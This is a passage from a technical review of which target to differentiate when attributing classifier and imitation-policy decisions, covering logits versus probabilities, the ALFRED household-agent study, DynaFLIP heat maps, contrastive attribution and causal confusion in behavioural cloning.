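| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The difference is large, especially for the runner-up. However, the choice of images and measure favours the probability map, because every image had a close rival and the score compares the two species directly.

A similar caution applies to path methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant of integrated gradients that introduces an image's coarse structure before its details. The method averaged 0.4046 on a masking score across three datasets and three classifiers when it used probabilities. Switching to logits lowered the score in all nine settings, by 0.1287 on average. But the score tracks the model's confidence as pixels appear and disappear, so it gives an advantage to methods that differentiate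 that same quantity.

Kim and colleagues describe the original integrated gradients as a method for probabilities, whereas *GAUGE* cites the paper that introduced it as an example of working with logits.

### When the probability gradient vanishes

The main argument for logits concerns confident predictions, where the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero. In an extreme example from Cai, a network classified an image as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

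Rescaling the map would recover its proportions in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds any probability above about $1 - 3 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1. The chosen class's output weight contains the factor $1 - p_c$, so it then becomes exactly zero. Only the rival classes' contributions remain, and rescaling can't restore the lost part. The log-probability has the same weakness.

For this reason, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses logits to attribute a language model's outputs to its internal components. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls logit gradients the more common choice in the field, but uses the negative log-probability to stay consistent with the theory of training it builds on. Lerma and Lucas compare the two kinds of score and generally favour probabilities. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that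 rely on the gradient at a single point. They see less of a problem with using probabilities in path methods, which also collect gradients where the model is less confident.

Cai's remedy is to add the two targets together:

$$F = z_c + \log p_c$$

Using the logit keeps the gradient from vanishing but also reintroduces the shared function. With the brightness input included, the robot's scores for Forward would be −0.245 for the mug, −0.122 for the word, 2.792 for the previous action and 3 for brightness, so brightness would still rank first.

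The log-odds of the action avoid both problems:

$$\log \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a} = z_a - \log \sum_{k \neq a} e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the log-odds is Wang and Wang's weighted contrast. It gives the action's logit a weight of 1 and its rivals' logits weights that add up to −1, so any function added to every logit cancels. The weights also don't shrink as the policy becomes more confident, which is why Yu and colleagues use the negative log-odds to trace a language model's answers to its training data. To keep the numerical advantage, a programmer has to compute the log-odds directly from the logits, because computing them from the probability fails once it rounds to 1. Even then, the gradient with respect to the inputs can be small if the logits barely change with the inputs.

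### Making the labels compete

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, combined the labels differently, by comparing their scores at each pixel. They had found that a network trained on handwritten digits produced a recognisable 3 in the gradient-times-input maps for several labels, including 5 and 7. Their method computes such a map from every label's logit. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen label only if that score is positive and the highest of all the labels' scores, or negative and the lowest. The method sets every other pixel to zero.

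When Gupta and Arora randomised any layer of VGG19, the map went almost blank. The method therefore passes the test of Adebayo and colleagues, unlike ordinary gradient times input, but largely because of its design. They estimate that, with random gradients, a pixel's chance of surviving is about one divided by the number of labels, or 1 in 1,000 on ImageNet. A blank map shows that the competition is strict, but it is weaker evidence that the surviving pixels explain a trained network's decision.

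Competition doesn't fully remove a shared function either, because a winning pixel keeps its original logit score. Brightness scores 3 for all three of the robot's actions. The paper's description says a pixel wins for a label only if its score for that label is higher than its score for every other label, which would remove brightness, but the pseudocode allows ties, so brightness would keep its score of 3. The mug still gets zero for Forward under both versions.

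Gupta and Arora say in a footnote that they also tried gradients of the softmax outputs, which "did not yield good methods". They give no data, so readers cannot tell whether vanishing gradients were the cause. The remark is weak evidence compared with the measurements of Eriksson and colleagues.

### From classes to actions

The same algebra applies to any policy that chooses among discrete actions through a softmax. For an imitation policy trained with cross-entropy, as for a classifier, adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't change the loss. But if a network's action scores predict future reward, adding a function to every score would make the predictions wrong.

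The number of options matters more, because the average of three randomly initialised weight vectors is much further from zero than the average of 1,000. A policy with a handful of actions may well have a larger shared function than the bird classifier did. Competition also removes less when there are few options. By Gupta and Arora's estimate, it would keep a third of the inputs in a randomised three-action policy, so the map would not go blank.

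The density explanation is harder to apply to action policies. Photographs of tiger cats resemble one another, but the views in which a robot should move forward may include corridors, kitchens and open doorways. We therefore have less reason to expect the "move forward" logit to encode a coherent picture of its class, and so less reason to trust its gradient just because it looks sensible.

The benefit of subtracting rivals will probably vary within an episode. Eriksson and colleagues selected images with a serious second candidate, as there is when a robot is deciding whether to turn or go straight. Halfway down a corridor, there may be no such candidate, and the probability gradient may be close to zero. None of these experiments includes an instruction or a previous action among the inputs. They also all score one prediction at a time, whereas a policy's action changes what the policy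 observes next.

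## The chosen action as target: household agents in ALFRED

A household agent receives an instruction and its own previous action along with each image, so an attribution can compare types of input as well as individual pixels. Jain and colleagues compared input types for four policies trained on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Most of the candidate targets listed earlier come from their paper. In an appendix, they compare the chosen action, the expert action, the training loss, all the logits and the interaction mask as targets, and settle on the chosen action.

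The list of targets grew over time. Jain's master's thesis, *Towards Explainable Embodied AI* (2021), offered only the policy's most likely action and, where available, the expert's action. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues then presented an early version of the comparison in *MAFEA*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

### The tasks and the policies

A typical ALFRED task is to rinse a mug and put it in the coffee maker. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) contains 8,055 demonstrations in 120 simulated rooms. A planning program with full knowledge of the room produced the demonstrations, which average about 50 steps. Crowd workers then watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote 25,743 descriptions, each with a goal and step-by-step instructions.

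The agent observes its surroundings only through its camera. Five of its 13 actions move it or turn its camera, seven act on an object (such as picking it up or slicing it), and one ends the episode. The seven object actions also need an interaction mask. The agent learns by imitation, with a cross-entropy loss on the expert action.

Jain and colleagues compared four published policies. Baseline, from Shridhar and colleagues, and MOCA are recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step. The other two are transformers. *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Pashevich, Schmid and Sun, 2021) presents E.T., which takes in every earlier frame of the episode. *Hierarchical Task Learning from Language Instructions with Unified Transformers and Self-Monitoring* (Zhang and Chai, 2021) presents HiTUT, which first predicts a sub-goal such as "go to the mug"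 and can go back and retry when an action fails.

### Computing the share of each input

The method is gradient times input, applied at the fusion layer, where the network brings together its features for vision, language and the previous action. If $x_i$ is one of these features and $p_a$ the probability of action $a$, the feature's score is

$$\alpha_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial \max_a p_a}{\partial x_i}$$

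The largest probability belongs to the chosen action, so this is the chosen-probability target. Jain and colleagues then pool the scores of each modality $m$ (vision, language or previous action) with the L2 norm,

$$A_m = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in m} \alpha_i^2}$$

and compare the three results as percentages. Squaring removes the signs. Two language features with scores of 0.3 and −0.4 give 0.5, just as 0.3 and 0.4 would. The percentages therefore measure how strongly each modality influences the chosen action's probability, whether it raises or lowers it. Stopping at the fusion layer also avoids the frozen image encoders in front of it, at the price of not showing which pixels matter.

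For the trained policies, Jain and colleagues sampled 100 of the 820 trajectories in the "validation-seen" set, whose rooms also occur in training. According to Zhang and Chai, the 820 are separately worded instructions for 251 demonstrations, so some of the 100 probably share images and actions. To see what the architecture contributes before any learning, Jain and colleagues also ran each policy with five random initialisations. They give the number of trajectories for these runs as 10 in a figure caption and 100 in an appendix.

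In all these runs the agent follows the expert's path. At each step the policy receives the image the expert saw and the action the expert had just taken, but the target is the policy's own most likely action.

### Which inputs the policies respond to

The table shows the attributions next to the policies' success rates on complete tasks, as Pashevich et al. and Zhang and Chai report them. "Unseen" rooms do not appear in training.

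| Policy | Largest share before training | Largest share after training | Tasks completed, seen rooms (%) | Tasks completed, unseen rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Previous action | Vision, by a little | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| MOCA | Previous action | Language, by a little | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| E.T. | Previous action and vision | Vision, by a lot | 46.6 | 7.3 |
| HiTUT | None; balanced | Vision, by a little | 25.2 | 12.4 |

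Jain and colleagues explain the shares before training by the architecture and the change after training by the data. They also observe that policies with more balanced initial shares perform better, with HiTUT the best of the four. That order holds in unseen rooms. In seen rooms, where they measured the attributions, E.T. completes far more tasks than HiTUT, both with extra synthetic training data (46.6 per cent) and without it (33.8 per cent). The pattern is weak evidence that balance helps, because there are only four policies and their order depends on the choice of rooms.

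For E.T., experiments that remove inputs broadly agree with the attributions. When Pashevich and colleagues trained it without any frames, its success in seen rooms fell from 33.8 to 0.5 per cent, but only to 23.7 per cent when they trained it without previous actions. Such experiments agree less well with the attributions for HiTUT, which give its inputs nearly equal shares. Zhang and Chai found that leaving out the images did not hurt its prediction of object actions, and that leaving out the instructions reduced its accuracy in predicting actions by only 1 to 2 percentage points. However, they retrained the network for each combination of inputs, so it could learn to get the same information from the remaining ones, whereas an attribution describes the network that had all its inputs, including redundant ones.

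The paper's results for Baseline are also inconsistent. In the appendix, Jain and colleagues plot attribution against progress through the episode, and their text describes Baseline's visual attribution as high, especially at the start and towards the end. The plot's caption, however, ranks the previous action first, vision second and language last. The main text reports a slight preference for vision, so the caption contradicts both passages. For MOCA and E.T., the text and captions agree on the leading modality. Without the underlying numbers, it isn't clear what Baseline relies on most.

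The pattern stayed much the same throughout the episode, although they had expected vision and the previous action to matter more while the agent explored, and language to matter more later. The pattern also differed little between object actions and movements.

### Following the instruction

An agent that works through its instructions in order should respond to later words as the episode goes on. To check this, Jain and colleagues score each word by gradient times input and compute the average position of the attribution. For an instruction of $n$ words with scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, it is

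$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,|\alpha_i|}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\alpha_i|}$$

$c$ is 0.55 when attribution is spread evenly over ten words and 1 when it is all on the last word. Over the episode, $c$ rose roughly linearly for MOCA but showed no such trend for Baseline and E.T. The comparison leaves out HiTUT because it receives only the current instruction.

Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Are you doing what I say?*, had reached nearly the opposite result for the same two recurrent policies. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, found the word with the largest gradient norm, and checked whether it belonged to the instruction the expert was carrying out at that moment. In seen rooms, it did 59 per cent of the time for Baseline and 38 per cent for MOCA, compared with 29 per cent for random attribution. In unseen rooms, both policies were close to chance.

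The different targets can't explain much of this, because whenever the policy's top action is also the expert's, the two gradients differ only by a factor and so rank the words identically. The summaries differ more. If a policy's highest-scoring word is in the right instruction but the rest of its attribution stays spread over the whole text, the average position of its attribution will hardly move. A policy can also shift its attribution steadily forward and still have its top word in a neighbouring instruction. Multiplying by the input may add to the difference.

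Chiang and colleagues also point out that MOCA completes far more tasks despite its lower score. We therefore can't use a policy's success to judge which of the two measures is right.

### What pooling and averaging do to the shares

The L2 norm makes a modality's share depend on how many features represent it, so the norm has no fixed relation to the modality's total effect. Baseline's visual vector has 2,500 entries, and its language encoder has a hidden size of 100. Suppose two modalities had vectors of these lengths. If every entry had the same attribution, the modality with the longer vector would receive five times the other's pooled score, since $\sqrt{2500/100} = 5$. If both modalities instead had the same total effect, spread evenly over their entries, the one with the longer vector would receive only a fifth of the other's score.

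Jain and colleagues defend the norm in two conflicting ways. In the main text, they want the share to depend on the number of features, because a designer who gives vision more features has built in a preference for vision. But in the appendix on limitations, they conclude that a fair comparison of policies with embeddings of different sizes requires scaling by size.

E.T. has a related problem. Its embeddings all have 768 entries, but its input includes every frame so far and only one previous action. If the pooled visual features include the earlier frames, the visual input gains entries at every step. This alone could explain part of the strong skew toward vision in E.T.'s attributions, and part of the rise in visual attribution that Jain and colleagues observe during its episodes.

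Because the target is a probability, steps where the agent is confident count for little in an average of raw scores. The paper describes its global result as the percentage of the average attribution, which suggests that the raw scores were averaged before being converted to percentages. If so, a step where the chosen action has a probability of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one where it has a probability of 0.99, assuming the inputs shift the logits equally in both.

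Confidence may also explain why HiTUT's attributions are low overall with occasional high peaks. A policy that is usually confident would produce this pattern even if it used its inputs as much as the other policies do. Converting each step's attributions to percentages before averaging would remove the effect, as would differentiating the log-odds.

### The case for the chosen action

Jain and colleagues argue for their target in one paragraph and report no experiment comparing it with the alternatives. Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

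They reject the loss because its gradient mixes what the agent uses to select an action with what would make it imitate the expert better. This objection holds when the policy and the expert disagree, as when the robot went forward instead of picking up the mug. When they agree, the loss gives exactly the same modality shares at that step as the chosen probability. Agreement is common on expert paths. Zhang and Chai report that HiTUT, given the expert's history, correctly predicted 82 per cent of movements and more than 98 per cent of object actions in unseen rooms. Weighted by how often each type of action occurs, the agreement rate is about 85 per cent of all steps. The choice between the two targets therefore changes the modality shares at roughly one step in seven, though it may also change how much each step counts in an average.

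In their view, using the expert action as the target would show the attributions that would have led the agent to take that action. This claim is too strong, because making the agent choose differently may require lowering the score of the action it chose.

Jain's thesis comes closest to a test, with two frames that have maps for both the policy's action and the expert's. The maps use XRAI, which ranks regions of an image instead of single pixels. In one frame, the policy chose to open a fridge, while the expert turned right. The map for opening the fridge highlighted the area around the handle and water dispenser, and the map for turning right gave the same area its lowest attribution. Softmax would lead one to expect this contrast, which Jain calls interesting, because whatever makes opening the fridge more likely has to take probability from other actions. The map for turning right may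 therefore show little about what would have made the agent turn.

Jain and colleagues see some merit in using all the logits together as the target, but worry that not every architecture allows a backward pass from every action. Baseline does, because a single layer computes all 13 logits, so the other 12 can be differentiated in the same way as the largest. The worry makes more sense for HiTUT, which has no single list of logits to combine because it handles movements and object actions as separate problems and predicts an object action's type and its object separately. Jain and colleagues don't mention the harder problem of how much weight to give each logit.

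They object to the interaction mask because it favours vision and some policies don't compute one. HiTUT, for example, only picks among masks from a separate object detector. By Zhang and Chai's counts, object actions also make up only about 18 per cent of steps in the validation-seen set, so a mask target would leave most steps unexplained.

The remaining argument in favor of the chosen action is that it is the natural target for finding the inputs that led to a decision. The formula supports this better than the wording of the appendix, which refers only to a scalar value for the most likely action. That wording would also allow the logit, which leaves out rival actions. But the pooled shares don't keep the signs of the scores, so they can't show which inputs led to the decision and which opposed it. An example in the thesis does keep the signs. When the agent opened a fridge, the words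 "turn to face the fridge" had positive scores, and words from earlier instructions had negative or neutral ones.

### Attribution on the expert's path

Jain and colleagues chose expert trajectories because most of the policies fail when acting on their own and end up in states unlike the training data, such as facing a wall. Attributions from agents stuck at walls would then dominate the results. This choice is reasonable for comparing architectures, but it means the attributions describe the policies in states the expert reached rather than in states they would reach themselves.

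On the expert's path, the policy's errors don't build up, because each new image follows from the expert's action. If the policy would have turned left where the expert moved forward, the attribution for that step explains an action that nobody took, and the next image shows the view from further ahead. Pashevich and colleagues measured the effect on performance using E.T. trained without synthetic data. In seen rooms, it completed 77.3 per cent of sub-goals when it started each one from the point the expert had reached, but only 33.8 per cent of whole tasks when it had to carry them out alone. In unseen rooms, the figures were 59.6 and 3.2 per cent.

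The previous action is the input whose attribution is most likely to differ between the expert's path and the agent's own. On the expert's path, the previous action is always sensible, and repeating it is often right. An agent that has walked into a wall, however, may keep moving forward because it has just moved forward, and measuring the previous action's contribution would be most useful there. Pashevich and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in E.T. Giving it access to all previous actions instead of only the last one lowered its success in seen rooms from 33.8 to 27.1 per cent. They suggest that it either relied on misleading correlations or overfitted to the demonstrations.

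The chosen action is well suited to studying these states because, unlike the loss and the expert action, it needs no demonstration. In ALFRED, a new demonstration is hard to supply once the agent has left the expert's path. Shridhar and colleagues explain that the planner would have to start again from the new state, and that sometimes no plan exists, for instance if the agent has sliced the only apple in a task that requires a whole one. Jain's thesis computed attributions along the policy's own path for two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. One could do the same for ALFRED and report successful steps, failed steps and repeated collisions separately, so that the collisions don't dominate the average.

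In later work, *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) replaces the action with task success as the target, for a robot-arm policy on 30 simulated tasks. The method, which uses no gradients, divides a successful run into phases and replaces one kind of input during one phase, for example the instruction with an empty text. The policy then continues from whatever state results. An input's score is the average difference it makes to success over many combinations of the other inputs.

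In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases, whereas Jain and colleagues found a steady pattern. The policies, tasks and methods all differ, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Kim and Park also compared their ranking with one based on how much the immediate action changes when an input is replaced. Replacing the highest-ranked inputs reduced success more under their ranking, which scored 0.810 against 0.670 for the other. The test favors their method because it measures task success, which is also their target.

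Using a success score as the target also takes a lot of computation. A task with five phases and four kinds of input needs 2,688 simulated runs at the paper's settings, whereas the chosen action's probability needs one backward pass per step. And because a success score covers a whole phase, it can't show why the agent took a particular action within that phase.

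## The loss and the expert's action as targets

When there is a demonstration, the target can also depend on the expert's action. In *DynaFLIP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use such a target to compare image encoders for robot arms, the parts of a policy that turn a camera picture into a list of features. They interpret the heat maps as showing the regions that "most strongly support accurate action prediction", which is a stronger claim than the gradient can justify.

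### Grad-CAM on a prediction error

DynaFLIP is a method for training such an encoder on 260,000 recorded movements of people and robots. It trains the encoder by bringing closer together the features of three descriptions of each movement: the change between video frames, a sentence about what happens, and the 3D paths of points in the scene. Lee and colleagues compare the trained encoder with three existing encoders made for robots (R3M, VC-1 and LIV) and three made for general use (DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP).

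Each encoder stays frozen, and only a small three-layer policy is trained on top. It receives the image features and the robot's state and predicts a continuous action. The policies learn from 25 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks in the simulator MetaWorld, and from 100 for each of six tasks in RLBench.

For the heat maps, they apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer or, in vision transformers, to a normalisation layer at the start of the last block. The target is the negative mean squared error between the predicted action $a$ and the expert's action $a^*$, each with $m$ coordinates:

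$$F = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (a_j - a_j^*)^2$$

The DynaFLIP maps concentrate on the objects the robot handles and where it touches them. The other encoders' maps more often spread over the background or irrelevant objects. Policies using DynaFLIP also succeed most often. They complete 78.9 per cent of MetaWorld trials, against 76.0 for LIV, the next best, and 54.0 per cent of RLBench trials, against 48.6.

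Some of the visual difference may come from resolution. The last layer of R3M and LIV has a 7 by 7 grid, while DynaFLIP divides the same image into 16 by 16 patches, so its maps can be sharper whatever parts of the image the policy uses. The comparison with DINOv2 is less confounded because DynaFLIP's training starts from that network.

### What the squared error weights

By the chain rule, the gradient of this target is

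$$\nabla F = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j} (a_j^* - a_j)\,\nabla a_j$$

Each coordinate's output weight is proportional to its error. Suppose the policy predicts (0.5, 0.1) and the expert's action was (0.5, 0.3), so the output weights are 0 and 0.2. Suppose also that the first coordinate is the gripper's sideways movement, which the policy bases on the position of a mug, and the second is its height, which the policy bases on the edge of the table. The map then shows the table edge and leaves out the mug, even though the policy used the mug to get the sideways movement exactly right. If the policy had also got the height right, both weights would be zero and the map would be empty.

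A nearly perfect prediction gives a very faint map, but the map looks as strong as any other once the software rescales it to its own maximum. The map's pattern depends on the small errors that remain, which in a well-trained policy may be little more than noise in the demonstrations.

The expert's action also determines the signs of the map's values. If the expert's second coordinate were −0.1 instead of 0.3, its output weight would be −0.2, and every value in the map would change sign before the ReLU step. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so the new map would highlight only regions that the old one left blank, even though the policy would have received the same image and predicted the same action.

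The maps therefore show which regions push the prediction towards the expert's action in the coordinates where it is still wrong, rather than what the policy used to make that prediction.

This complicates the comparison between encoders, because each policy makes its own errors, so each map weights the outputs differently. One map may mostly concern the gripper's height and another its sideways movement. Differentiating the same coordinate for every encoder would be fairer. Lee and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that DynaFLIP preserves information relevant to control. They trained small networks to predict the robot's joint angles and the positions of objects from the frozen features. DynaFLIP scored high on this test, which shows only that the information is available to a policy.

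If we treat the predicted action as the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the log-density of the expert's action is the negative squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant. Lee and colleagues' target, the squared error, is thus a continuous version of the discrete target that uses the expert action's log-probability, and it fades in the same way as the policy improves.

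### Measuring the loss by removal

The slope of the squared error at a single point is a poor way to find out which regions support accurate prediction, though the question is reasonable. The squared error is flat at its minimum, so when the sideways movement is exactly right, a tiny change to the mug hardly affects the error, even though hiding the mug altogether could make the movement badly wrong.

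Suppose the first coordinate is 0.5 times the mug input and the second is 0.1 times the table-edge input, with both inputs equal to 1. Three ways of attributing the negative squared error then give:

| Method | Mug | Table edge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Rise in the error when the input is set to zero | 0.125 | 0.025 |

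The mug is five times as important as the table edge when importance is measured by removal, but the gradient assigns the mug zero importance. Integrated gradients agrees with removal here because each input affects only one coordinate.

Some of the methods in the survey *Explaining by Removing* score each feature by whether it makes the output more or less correct. If $f(x_S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in a set $S$, and $y$ is the correct answer, the quantity of interest for the loss is

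$$v(S) = -\ell\big(f(x_S),\, y\big)$$

The methods in the survey compare this value with and without a feature, so they can credit the mug even when the prediction is perfect. Two of them, L2X and REAL-X, replace the correct answer with the model's own output for the full input, which removes the need for an expert. This replacement would not work with a gradient of squared error, because the error between an output and itself is zero and has zero slope.

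Methods that remove features also have to replace them with something. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents SAGE, which scores each feature by how much adding it lowers the loss across a whole dataset, averaged over the possible sets of other features already present. In its ideal form, SAGE fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the visible ones. Two features that determine each other then get equal scores, even if the model uses only one of them.

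Covert and colleagues note that this may be desirable. It is useful for finding which features carry information about the answer, but misleading for finding which features the policy uses. Their practical algorithm draws the missing values independently of the visible ones, so its scores reflect the model's mechanism more closely.

### The expert's logit

For a policy with discrete actions, the target can instead be the logit of the expert's action, whose gradient doesn't shrink as imitation improves. The gradient shows which inputs support the expert's action, even if the policy chose a different one.

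Using the logit of the expert's action as the target helps to locate a fault. When the household robot went forward instead of picking up the mug, the mug had a score of 1 for Pick's logit. The policy had therefore learned to connect mugs with picking up, and the problem was its stronger tendency to repeat the previous action. If the score had been zero, a slightly clearer view of the mug would not have raised Pick's logit, which would have pointed to a different fault. More demonstrations with mugs might help with that fault, but they would be a less obvious remedy for the tendency to repeat the previous action.

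The logit of the expert's action still describes the policy, not the expert. If most training demonstrations with mugs were in a kitchen with a red wall, the wall might raise Pick's logit too. The map would then show the wall as support for the expert's action, although the expert ignored it.

### Contrasting the expert's action with the chosen one

The natural target for explaining an error is the difference between the logit of the chosen action and the logit of the expert's action. The best evidence on whether such contrasts help comes from language models, where the choice is between words.

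Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which grammar decides between two words. For instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". They used 12 kinds of sentence pair and two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores generally matched the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one.

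They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability, with or without an explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. In the erasure method, an input word's score is the change in the output when its embedding is set to zero.

| Explanation shown | All cases | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
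| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

The gains from contrast are significant in Yin and Neubig's statistical model, which allows for differences between students and word pairs, but they are small. With about 800 answers per row, a simple comparison of two rows has a standard error of roughly 2.4 percentage points, more than either overall gain. When the language model was wrong, the students did barely better than chance even with contrastive explanations. However, they had to guess an unknown output, and that is harder than diagnosing a known error, which is what a robot's developer would usually want to do.

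Tan and colleagues start from known errors. They trace the contrast between the wrong word and the correct one back to the prompt with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Positive scores mark words that favour the error, and negative scores mark words that favour the correct answer. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but a small model wrote one. The word "commas" had no negative score in that model but a clear one in a larger model from the same family.

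Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting a relevant word, and it was the most common one in all four of their benchmarks. The opposite pattern, overweighting an irrelevant word, was also frequent in programming and in tasks for software agents. On average, masking about two of the highest-ranked words stopped the model from making its error. In mathematics, however, many errors remained unexplained. When a model wrote the wrong digit after a power calculation, no word in the prompt was an obvious cause.

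A contrast alone cannot always distinguish these patterns. A score of zero for "commas" could mean that the word affects neither logit, or that it raises both equally. For a policy, it would be worth also attributing the expert's logit and the chosen logit separately, which takes one more backward pass.

Tan and colleagues also examined what changed when larger models corrected a small model's errors. The scores of the instruction words became negative, which they take as evidence that the larger models had improved for the right reasons. Some of this shift is automatic, because the scores add up, at least roughly, to the difference between the logits, and that difference is negative once the model gives the correct word the higher logit. The instruction's contribution to the shift is more informative, because a model could also have corrected its errors by responding differently to the rest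 of the text.

Their procedure for choosing the error also applies to policies. They analyse the first word where the output goes wrong. For a policy, the corresponding step is the first one where its action differs from the expert's. In a simulator, a researcher could force the expert's action at that step, let the policy continue and see whether it completes the task. If the policy also succeeds with its own action, there is no error to explain.

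### What the loss cannot show about the expert

The loss depends on the policy, the observation and the expert's action, but not on why the expert took that action. This is a further problem for Jain and colleagues' view of the loss as a guide to what the agent should look at. If one driver brakes for a pedestrian and another brakes because a passenger shouts, they leave the same record, and the loss gradient is the same for both.

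de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an example where this matters. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's behaviour well in recorded data but is useless on the road.

To illustrate the loss gradient for such a policy, suppose the logit for braking is 4 times the light input, minus 2, the logit for driving on is 0, and the policy ignores pedestrians. In both frames below, a pedestrian is in the road and the expert brakes.

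| Frame | Brake light | Probability of braking | Loss | Loss gradient: light | Loss gradient: pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert starts to brake | 0 | 0.119 | 2.13 | −3.52 | 0 |
| Expert continues to brake | 1 | 0.881 | 0.13 | −0.48 | 0 |

In the first frame, the policy fails to brake for the pedestrian. The gradient correctly shows that a brighter brake light would bring the policy's action closer to the expert's, but using it to decide where the policy should look would make the confusion worse. The pedestrian gets a score of exactly zero because the policy doesn't respond to pedestrians, and no gradient with respect to the inputs can show that it should.

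The gradient with respect to the weights is more useful here. If the policy had a pedestrian input with a weight of zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight would be −0.881 in the first frame, so a training step would increase the weight. But frames in which the expert has just started to brake are rare, and in all the others the light predicts the action as well as the pedestrian does.

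### Policies that copy the previous action

de Haan and colleagues produced this kind of confusion deliberately. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of two control tasks and three Atari games. One network in each pair could also see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When they acted on their own, the one with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, it had the lower loss on held-out data and still earned less reward.

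They found the same pattern in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had obtained for driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one policy received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
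| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

(The original calls the first row perplexity, but perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so the figures are probably the loss itself.)

A policy can copy the previous action without an explicit record of it, because two consecutive frames often show what the expert just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action is right in every frame except the one where the light changes, but in practice it would never drive off.

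One test for copying measured how well a small network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine, using six simulated bodies that had to walk, run or reach. In every case, the imitating policy was more predictable than the expert it had learned from. For the one-legged hopper, the prediction error was about eight times smaller for the imitator than for the expert.

Wen and colleagues then trained policies to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped predict the next one. For the hopper, this increased the error on held-out demonstrations more than tenfold, yet the average reward rose from 293 to 683, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A policy with a lower imitation loss can therefore behave worse, so an input that reduces the loss isn't necessarily one the policy should use.

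Attribution can still help expose copying. If the number in the corner of the Pong screen has a high attribution score for the chosen action, the policy responds to that number. But only someone who knows what the number means can tell that it records the past and is not part of the game.

De Haan and colleagues get the missing information by experiment. They train one network that can act on any subset of the input factors, then run it with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions. Testing subsets by reward worked within tens of episodes on the two control tasks. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

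### Human gaze as outside evidence

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence about the expert directly, by recording where people look while they demonstrate a task. It assumes that people look at what matters for their decision and that distractions don't affect their gaze, though it acknowledges that this isn't always true.

From the recordings, they build a mask for each frame that is bright where the person looked and also includes, more faintly, where the person looked shortly before and after. During training, they add a second term to the imitation loss:

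$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}$$

The gaze term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the squared difference between this mask and a map of how active the last convolutional layer is at each position. The policy needs no gaze data after training.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and trained policies with and without the previous action displayed on the screen. The table gives the average improvement in score over ordinary imitation. GRIL, an earlier method, trains the network to predict the gaze position along with the action. OREO hides random objects during training and uses no gaze.

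| Method | Ordinary games (%) | Previous action on screen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9 | 29.3 |

The benefit of GABRIL roughly doubles when the screen shows a misleading number, as one would expect if gaze helps against causal confusion. But in 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the number on screen still scored lower than ordinary imitation without the number. In the driving simulator CARLA, with 200 demonstrations of ten tasks, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and by 8.5 per cent on new ones.

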